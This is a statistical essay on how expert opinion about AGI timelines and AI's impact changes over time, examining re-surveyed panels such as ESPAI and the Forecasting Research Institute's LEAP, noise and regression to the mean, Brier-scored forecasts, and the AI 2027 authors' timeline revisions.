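Researchers therefore believed that support for scaling was almost three times as common as it actually was. The enthusiasts seem to have been the more conspicuous side in this case, although Mounk complains that sceptics get more attention than they deserve. Respondents to the same survey were nearly evenly split on whether a language model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, so those who doubted it were hardly a fringe in 2022 either.

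The two surveys can't show whether doubts about scaling grew or shrank between 2022 and 2025, because one concerned problems in language processing and the other concerned AGI. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. By 2025 companies were adding new training methods to larger models, and someone who counted these methods as new approaches might doubt scaling and still expect AGI soon.

That combination of views appears in the October 2026 poll, which the publication Cybernews ran online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about the greatest risk of AI") reports that 22.3 per cent of the 103 respondents thought AGI already existed and another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years, which makes 68 people. But 54 people said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. The two groups add up to 122, so at least 19 people must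 belong to both and either expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

This survey is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Four people (3.9 per cent) said that AGI cannot be built, and even if the sample were random, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent. Playtech describes the participants only as researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that were not peer-reviewed. Its definition of AGI, a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, is also easier to meet than HLMI.

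According to Playtech's headline, almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, apparently in the same poll. In ESPAI two years earlier, 34 per cent preferred a slower pace, but respondents were asked which pace would make them most optimistic, and the two samples have little in common.

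## Panels that question the same experts again

A simple formula separates changes of mind from turnover. If the field stays the same size and a fraction w of its members remain until the second survey, the share of sceptics changes by

> w × (change among stayers) + (1 − w) × (newcomers' share − leavers' share)

Suppose half the members stay, so w is 0.5. At the first survey, 40 per cent of the stayers and 40 per cent of the leavers doubt that machines will outperform people at most jobs by 2050. The stayers keep their views, but only 20 per cent of the newcomers share that doubt. The first term is zero and the second is 0.5 × (20 − 40), or −10. Scepticism falls from 40 to 30 per cent although nobody has changed their mind.

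The two terms can also cancel out. If the share of sceptics among the stayers had risen from 40 to 60 per cent, the first term would be +10 and both surveys would find 40 per cent. Opinion would look stable even though many established researchers had become sceptics. In a growing field such as AI, newcomers have even more influence, because they make up a larger share of the second group than the leavers did of the first.

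A panel measures how much of the change in opinion comes from experts who answered both surveys, and researchers can then attribute the rest to turnover among respondents. But the change among those who answered both is a net figure, which is zero if ten people give up a doubt and ten others acquire it. The claim about a hardened minority concerns individuals, so testing it requires each person's answers from both surveys.

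### Questioning the 2016 respondents again

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress* what they believe was the first attempt to question the same experts again about AI progress. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first ESPAI survey three years earlier. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that the team could match to their earlier ones.

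The group's combined date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so these researchers became, if anything, more sceptical about future progress. In a group this small, a shift of that size would appear about one time in ten even if their views had not changed.

Each person answered in the same format both times. Twenty-two estimated the chance of HLMI within a set number of years, and 27 estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach a set level. The table shows the median answers.

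| Question | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |

The people who gave chances cut them by half or more. Three years had passed, so someone with unchanged views should have given slightly higher chances the second time. The people who gave years hardly changed their answers, with the median date for a 50 per cent chance moving from 2063 to 2059. Zhang and colleagues also tested the change in each person's own answers. A result as strong as the first group's would occur by chance 3 per cent of the time, and one as strong as the second group's 86 per cent of the time. Because they tested two groups, the first result is borderline.

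A median can stay the same while individuals move in both directions. Among the 27 who gave years, the average wait for a 90 per cent chance fell from 11,315 years in 2016 to 625 in 2019, so at least one of them must have cut their estimate by more than 10,000 years. That person's first answer was close to "never". They may have reconsidered, or they may have carelessly typed a huge number the first time.

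Sixty-eight people rated both times whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity. Their average rating, on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), moved by less than 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample, in which 289 people forecast when HLMI would arrive. Their combined date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample analysed in the same way. But the fresh sample was asked about an easier milestone, at which machines do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. Giving a similar date for an easier milestone would suggest that the fresh sample was slightly more sceptical.

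On narrower milestones, the fresh sample was clearly more optimistic than the researchers surveyed in 2016. It gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones, and its date for AI writing a New York Times bestseller was 2034 instead of 2059. The re-contacted researchers did not show the same shift, and those who answered in years gave somewhat later dates than before. Turnover among researchers would produce this pattern, but a change in wording could also explain part of it. The 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. That change makes dates later, so it could explain the re-contacted group's later dates but not the fresh sample's optimism. The re-contacted group had only 41 people for these questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

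### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Forty-nine people questioned twice are too few to identify a small minority. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started a much larger panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel, LEAP, as the first continuous one for AI experts, but also notes that the 2022 wave of ESPAI matched some respondents to their 2016 answers.

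By the third survey, 339 experts had completed at least one: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. This is a broader definition of expertise than ESPAI's. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, who have a record of highly accurate forecasts, mostly in geopolitical tournaments.

The institute looked for experts whom policymakers were likely to consult. It used lists of highly cited authors, highly rated conference papers, contributors to leading AI models, staff at policy organisations and Time magazine's 100 most influential people in AI. Experts could also recommend colleagues. Of the about 4,000 people on the lists, 280 (7 per cent) took part. Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the industry list did.

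Two groups' shares of respondents differed noticeably from their shares of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about dangers from AI, made up 28 per cent of respondents but 14 per cent of those invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 8 per cent of respondents and 18 per cent of those invited. The institute adjusts for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, which barely changes the main results. But if the most stubborn sceptics in every group ignored the invitation, weighting the other answers cannot make up for their absence.

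Panel members receive five or six questions about once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, with extra prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. They spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, while superforecasters spend 90. Members also explain their forecasts in writing, which helps distinguish a sceptic with a specific objection from one who rejects the subject altogether.

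Some experts drop out of the panel even though they are paid. The number who completed the survey fell by 23 per cent from the first wave to the second, then by 4 per cent to the third. Murphy and colleagues warn that further losses could distort the panel's results on how views change, and plan to monitor the losses.

### Questions that the panel will settle

The institute scores most LEAP forecasts against outside data, such as official figures on electricity use. Some questions, such as whether AI progress has been fast, have no such source. For these, panel members predict what the panel will say later.

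In the first wave, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Members then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow.

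Murphy and colleagues originally presented these figures as chances, writing that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario being the closest match. Some summaries also left out the words about the closest match, which made it sound as though experts expected the scenario to come true as described. Readers objected to both in November 2025. The objection to calling the figures chances was the more serious, because a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "slow" and 70 per cent "moderate" would answer 30 for the slow scenario, even though she thinks there is no chance that it will come first.

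The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panel members to choose the rapid scenario.

A later question avoids this mistake by asking for a probability, but it still depends on a vote. In spring 2026, members gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 per cent. An expert who thinks her colleagues are easily impressed could give a high answer while doubting that AGI will ever exist.

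Answers to such questions are therefore poor evidence of a hardened minority. A sceptic might raise her forecast because her colleagues are becoming less sceptical, without changing her own view. The result would also depend on who is still on the panel when it votes. If sceptics left sooner than others, turnover alone could produce a majority for AGI.

### Expected impact, nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers with those from the first wave, in summer 2025. The question was how important AI would be to society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level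 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

Each member divided 100 per cent probability among the levels. The institute multiplied each level by its probability and added the results to get that member's expected level. A member who gives 50 per cent to level 7 and 50 per cent to level 8 has an expected level of 7.5.

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
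|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so new members cannot have caused the rise. A change of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far and ended about where the experts had started.

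The level that people thought most likely also rose. Among matched experts, the share who chose "technology of the century" increased from 38 to 53 per cent. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" in 2025, with 38 per cent, to "technology of the century" in 2026, with 43 per cent.

In the full samples of each wave, the experts' average probability that AI would reach at least level 8 rose from 63 to 70 per cent, while their average for level 9 or above rose from 32 to 35 per cent. On the whole, experts became more confident that AI would be very important, but not much more confident that it would rival the rise of agriculture.

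Individual forecasts changed much less uniformly than the averages suggest. Of the matched participants, 74 per cent (about 195 people) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15 per cent (about 40) rose by more than one level and 11 per cent (about 29) fell by more than one. If the 69 who moved more than one level had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 29 would occur more than a fifth of the time. This does not mean that the rise in the averages was due to chance, because the averages also reflect many smaller moves. But a considerable number of experts became more sceptical about AI's impact while the averages rose.

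People who left the panel are missing from this comparison. The 264 are about two-thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who had completed at least one of the first three surveys. If 20 of those 399, or 5 per cent, were hardened sceptics, and they were twice as likely as the others to drop out, only about 7 would remain among the 264. An estimate based on the panel would then put hardened sceptics at less than 3 per cent of experts, even if none of them had changed their mind.

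The institute had originally planned to wait until the panel's second year, which began in June 2026, before repeating questions. The next two waves, the ninth and tenth, dealt with other topics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), on the ninth, does not compare its results with earlier answers. The tenth was about possible benefits, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

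### Why the 74 per cent are not a hardened core

The LEAP result does not show that three-quarters of experts ignore what AI systems can do, because many of those who stayed within one level were probably not sceptics about AI's impact to begin with. The experts' average was already close to "technology of the century" in 2025. The 74 per cent includes anyone who expected AI to be as important as agriculture and still expected it nine months later. Experts near the top of the scale, such as someone at 9.2 with only 0.8 left, could not have risen by more than one level, however impressed they were.

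One level is also a large change. Suppose an expert put all her probability on "technology of the decade" in 2025 and moved 80 per cent of it to "technology of the century" in 2026. Most people would call this a change of mind, but her expected level rose only from 7.0 to 7.8, so she counts as unchanged.

Others may have had no reason to change their forecasts. Anyone who had expected roughly the progress that took place between the two waves had already included it in their first forecast. The question was also about society in 2040. An expert who doubts that AI will change the economy quickly, because firms and regulators are slow to adapt, would learn little about the speed of adaptation from nine months of better models.

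To find possible holdouts, researchers would have to start with the people whose expected level was low in 2025 and count how many still gave a low level later. Averages cannot replace this count. In the first wave, experts gave an average probability of 16 per cent that AI would be no more important than a "technology of the year", such as the video cassette recorder. This could mean that one expert in six was certain of it and the rest ruled it out, or that every expert thought it was possible but unlikely.

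On other questions, many individual experts did give low forecasts. Asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of experts gave a chance of 30 per cent or less and another quarter gave at least 81 per cent. Across all the questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51 per cent of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between people and 49 per cent to individuals' own uncertainty, which leaves those individuals room to change their forecasts.

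### Noise and regression to the mean

People often give different answers to the same question without having learned anything new. They may interpret a word differently, be in a hurry or choose a round number. Distributing 100 per cent across a ten-level scale leaves a lot of room for such variation.

Random variation in answers could explain almost none of the large individual moves in LEAP or nearly all of them, depending on its size. Suppose that everyone's real view stayed the same and that each answer varied around it in a bell curve. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 0.3 levels, only 2 per cent of people would move by more than one level between surveys. At 0.5 levels, 16 per cent would, and at 0.6 levels, 24 per cent. In LEAP, 26 per cent did. Such variation should not, however, raise a whole group's average.

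Noise also creates a trap for anyone who studies people with extreme forecasts. Some of those who give a very low answer are really that sceptical, while others happened to answer lower than usual and will probably answer higher next time. As a group they will tend to move towards the average even if nobody's real view has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean:

> expected second answer = average + r × (first answer − average)

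Here r is the share of the variation between people's answers that reflects lasting differences in their views. It is 1 if the answers contain no noise and 0 if the variation is all noise. Suppose r is 0.7 and the average stays at 7.86. Experts who first gave 6.0 will give about 6.6 on average the second time, and those who first gave 9.5 will give about 9.0. A researcher might wrongly conclude that evidence had persuaded some of the sceptics and disappointed some of the enthusiasts.

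If researchers select people for their low first forecasts and do not correct for that selection, they will overestimate how persuadable the sceptics are. This objection applies less to the rise in the superforecasters' estimates, because the institute chose these forecasters for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, not for low forecasts about AI.

To measure the noise, researchers should ask a random part of the panel the same question again after a short interval, perhaps two weeks. The interval has to be long enough for people to forget exactly what they answered and short enough that little happens in AI. Almost all the differences between the two sets of answers will then be noise. Nine months is too long, because the differences would also include real changes of mind.

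The panel's own reports also influence the answers. LEAP members can see how their forecasts compare with other people's, and Murphy and colleagues expect them to adjust their forecasts as results come in. A member whose forecast is far below the median may move towards it out of respect for her colleagues' judgement, rather than in response to anything an AI system did. That can be reasonable, but it resembles the behaviour of the floaters in Galam and Jacobs's model, who adopt the majority view of whichever group they meet. Researchers could separate this effect from reactions to AI itself by withholding the comparison from a random half of the panel.

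### A panel test for a hardened minority

A panel could identify sceptics who are hardened by their own standards if its organisers combined four things:

1. **A low starting forecast.** The organisers average two answers given a couple of weeks apart, so that they do not select people who merely had a low day.
2. **A prior commitment.** Each person names an event that would change her forecast and says what the new forecast would be.
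3. **The event.** It then happens, according to criteria that everyone accepted beforehand.
4. **No movement beyond noise.** The organisers ask again and compare her change with the amount by which answers vary in a short-interval retest.

LEAP already collects something close to the second item. In its ninth wave, experts forecast the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put this at 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. An expert who gave those two numbers has said in advance that her forecast should be five times as high after rapid progress as after slow progress. If progress is rapid and she still says 2 per cent in 2031, she will need to explain why her forecast is not higher.

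Evidence that a forecast was wrong can arrive quickly. In the eighth wave, members forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Everyone who had forecast less than that was already wrong, with more than seven months of the year left. These experts would be worth questioning again, but if they kept their longer-term forecasts, that would prove little unless they had said beforehand that such a result would matter.

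Organisers can use experts' written reasons to decide what to ask them. Several experts with low forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems argued that today's language models recombine known ideas and cannot produce the new concepts that a solution would need. The organisers could ask them what sort of proof would refute this argument. Others gave low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding the money. These experts could accept that an AI system had found a proof and leave their forecasts unchanged without being stubborn.

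The fourth item is hard to apply to individuals because their answers are noisy. Suppose a sceptic gives a forecast of 5 per cent and says that a certain event would raise it to 30, which multiplies her odds by about eight. Suppose also that noise typically doubles or halves the odds in a single answer. If the organisers count people as unmoved when their odds rise less than threefold, they will wrongly label about 15 per cent of those who update as they said they would, and miss about 13 per cent of those whose views do not change. In a group of 50 low forecasters who all update as they said they would, about eight would look hardened after one event. If the organisers required the same failure on three separate questions, they would expect to mislabel fewer than one.

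A person can also have a good reason for breaking her commitment, such as learning that the test questions had leaked or that other news pointed the opposite way. The organisers should ask for exceptions in advance and for an explanation afterwards. If she listed leaked questions as an exception and they did leak, she has kept to her standards. If she gives an exception she hadn't listed every time, the claim that she has hardened becomes much more plausible. The organisers should put members who decline to name any event in a separate group, since some may find the exercise pointless or object to AI on moral grounds that no forecast captures.

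Researchers can use the same test on believers. A panel member who gives a 95 per cent chance of rapid progress can say what she would conclude if it didn't happen by a certain date. Without that comparison, researchers could not tell whether sceptics are unusually stubborn or whether every side has a few stubborn people.

The panel's size limits what even this test could establish. If 2 per cent of experts were hardened sceptics, a group of 264 would contain about five. Finding five would rule out a share of 20 per cent, but the true share could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 4.4 per cent, and five people are too few to study what hardened sceptics have in common. If the test found none, the true share could still be about 1 per cent, or higher if hardened sceptics are less likely to join a panel.

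## Expert forecasts checked against results

Some experts have already made the kind of commitment that such a panel would require. A researcher who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 has accepted an event and a deadline, and has stated how much a win would surprise her. If AI wins, she cannot complain that her critics decided afterwards what should impress her. Forecasts with known outcomes are therefore the fairest available test of whether people resist evidence. However, a failed forecast shows only that she was wrong, and whether she resists evidence depends on how she responds to the result.

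Many public predictions are too vague to test this way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 precisely enough to check, and gives it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

> Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

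The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Researchers average the scores over many questions because even a perfect forecaster's 80 per cent forecasts fail one time in five, so a single score means little.

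### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Four concerned tests of AI ability: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

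| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no predictions, the superforecasters' olympiad forecasts get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' get 0.84 (lower is better). An uninformed guess of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

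These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as they did in 2024. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The superforecasters' doubts about AI were therefore a specific mistake rather than a sign that they were worse forecasters than the experts.

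Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the result cannot settle the dispute over how dangerous AI is. Few of the resolved questions were about AI, so the comparison may have missed a relationship.

LEAP's forecasters made a similar error several years later. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, nearly five years early.

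The panel did somewhat better on METR's measure of task length, which stood at about 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. METR's May figure of just over 3 hours had already passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year, but was just below the median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the measure to reach eight hours by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, which would require about 2.6-fold growth from the May figure.

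The ESPAI surveys asked about dozens of narrower milestones, and researchers placed some of them much too late. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, and language models could do so by 2023. But they expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and robots still could not do that then.

The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a median date of 2045 for AI proving theorems fit for the top journals, and 2050 for solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In November 2026 thezvi reported in *AI #196*, a weekly news round-up, that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic had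 since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is a second-hand report of an extraordinary claim. If the proof stands, it came 24 years before the median forecast, though sceptics could reasonably ask how much of the work Alpoge did.

The same proof would probably settle LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems. By Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) figures, the most doubtful quarter of experts would then have a Brier score of 0.49 or worse, and the most confident quarter would have 0.04 or better.

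About half of all milestones should arrive before their median forecast dates, so an early arrival does not necessarily mean the forecast was wrong. To show that researchers are too sceptical about the pace of progress, one would have to check the whole list and find that far more than half arrived early. A few striking examples are not enough, because people remember milestones such as the olympiad better than ones such as laundry.

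Researchers changed their forecasts for these tasks surprisingly little after the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of one year. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier over the same period. Grace and colleagues' respondents evidently did not base that change on what they had learned about particular tasks.

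### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, AI automates its own development during 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans, by early 2028. In early 2026 the group checked the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025.

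AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on these numbers at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The results varied widely:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when a leading AI company was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

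The SWE-bench score started at 72 per cent, so it rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. AI also sped up AI research less than the scenario predicted. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts explains that this measure scored badly mostly because the group had revised its estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start.

The authors graded their own predictions, which might make people distrust the result, but they chose the less flattering of two averages. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the result. The average of the individual predictions was higher, at 75 per cent. A bigger problem is that they later found an error in a graph of task lengths published with the scenario. Progress ran at 66 per cent of the pace on that graph but at 104 per cent of the pace their model should have shown,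 so the result depends on which of the two is treated as the forecast.

The scenario was also not quite its authors' best guess. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author and superforecaster, says that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, posted when the scenario came out, explained that Kokotajlo's median had since moved to 2028, although 2027 was still his most likely single year.

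On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the date for "weakly general AI" also moved later between 2025 and 2026, and stood at August 2028 in July 2026. The forecast has been revised, but no result has yet shown the earlier date to be wrong. To meet the criteria, a single system has to pass a type of Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game quickly. AI could have all these abilities for some time before anyone tests a single system on all of them.

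People who expect rapid AI progress sometimes underestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exact for tests of machine-learning research and very hard mathematics, too high for SWE-bench Verified (88 per cent against an actual 81) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62 per cent against an actual 82). The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. One participant, who checked her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had also been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

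Epoch AI also compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found them about equally accurate. This may be partly because they disagree about what the tests mean rather than what the scores will be. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who thinks such AI is decades away, differ largely in this way. Erdil could predict every score correctly and still have no reason to bring his date forward. A year of results is therefore little evidence of which view is right, and someone who keeps his view afterwards is not resisting the evidence.

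### Kokotajlo and Lifland's revisions

Few forecasters have published their changes of mind as often as Kokotajlo and Lifland. The table gives the dates by which each thought a milestone had a 50 per cent chance of arriving. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would rather keep than the best human research team working without it.

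| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, and to 2035 that November. Some of the shift came from evidence, including a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. Corrections to the group's own model, which reflected no new information about AI, also contributed.

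After the forecast moved to later dates, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, said that the expert behind the grim forecast had changed his mind. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that they had never confidently predicted 2027. They also changed their public model to use Kokotajlo's assumptions by default instead of Lifland's. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with the model's earlier output would have overstated how far Kokotajlo had pushed back his own forecast.

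By April 2026 both men were moving their forecasts earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that the group had promised to update in both directions. The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), was published in August and moved the dates only slightly earlier.

The large change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate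 all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Anyone whose model gave a result less than a 4 per cent chance should revise at least the model, if not their view. But this result is an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. In the same month Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time had grown much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Both findings may be correct, because progress at Anthropic could speed up while AI still struggled with messy work at OpenAI, but they imply different dates.

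Kokotajlo and Lifland clearly respond to evidence, but some readers thought they had responded late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi complained that many of the November revisions seemed to correct an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. Arguably, though, a company's account of its own success deserves more scepticism than METR's report did.

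### When a series of forecasts is rational

A forecaster updates too late when she expects her forecast to rise or fall on average but hasn't yet adjusted it. Suppose she gives an event a 40 per cent chance today, but thinks next month's news is equally likely to move her to 30 or to 60. The average is 45, so that should be her forecast now. Today's forecast should always equal the expected value of tomorrow's, so a Bayesian's opinions cannot drift in a predictable direction.

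FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) applies this rule to the dates given by well-known AI forecasters. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved theirs later, as did the Metaculus community, and only one moved theirs earlier. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The author has a feeling about which way the next change will go, and so suspects that it should already have happened.

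The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), turned the rule into a test that needs only the forecasts themselves. It compares two quantities:

> movement = the sum of the squared changes in the probability
>
> reduction in uncertainty = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

Here p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty, p(1 − p), is greatest at 50 per cent, where it is 0.25, and is zero once the outcome is known. For a rational forecaster, the squared change in the forecast equals the fall in uncertainty on average. This is because the expected value of the new forecast equals the old one, so the expected squared change is the expected square of the new forecast minus the square of the old one, which is also the expected fall in p(1 − p). Adding up the steps gives the same result for a whole series of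 forecasts.

A forecaster might go from 10 to 30, 60 and finally 100 per cent as an event approaches and then happens. Her movement is 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.29, while her uncertainty fell from 0.09 to zero. Movement should equal the reduction in uncertainty on average, but hers was more than three times as large, which looks like overreaction.

It need not be, because the equality holds only on average. Suppose she was right at every step about the chances of good and bad news, and that bad news always ruled the event out. Then she could have followed any of four paths:

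| Path | Chance of this path | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0% | 66.7% | 0.01 |
| 10%, 30%, 0% | 16.7% | 0.13 |
| 10%, 30%, 60%, 0% | 6.7% | 0.49 |
| 10%, 30%, 60%, 100% | 10% | 0.29 |

Weighted by their chances, the movements average exactly 0.09. Someone who saw only the last path would accuse a perfectly rational forecaster of overreacting.

Over many questions, more movement than reduction suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news, and less suggests that she responds too weakly. A forecaster who goes from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of 10 points has a movement of 0.05 and a reduction of 0.25. If her forecasts usually looked like that, she would be responding to news too slowly.

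The test cannot catch every stubborn sceptic. A sceptic might say 10 per cent and ignore all news until the outcome is known. If a tenth of the events she doubts happen, her average movement is 0.09 and she passes. Her forecasts alone cannot show whether she ignored useful news or received none. If four-tenths of them happen, her average movement is 0.33 and she fails for moving too much, even though she moved only once the outcomes were known.

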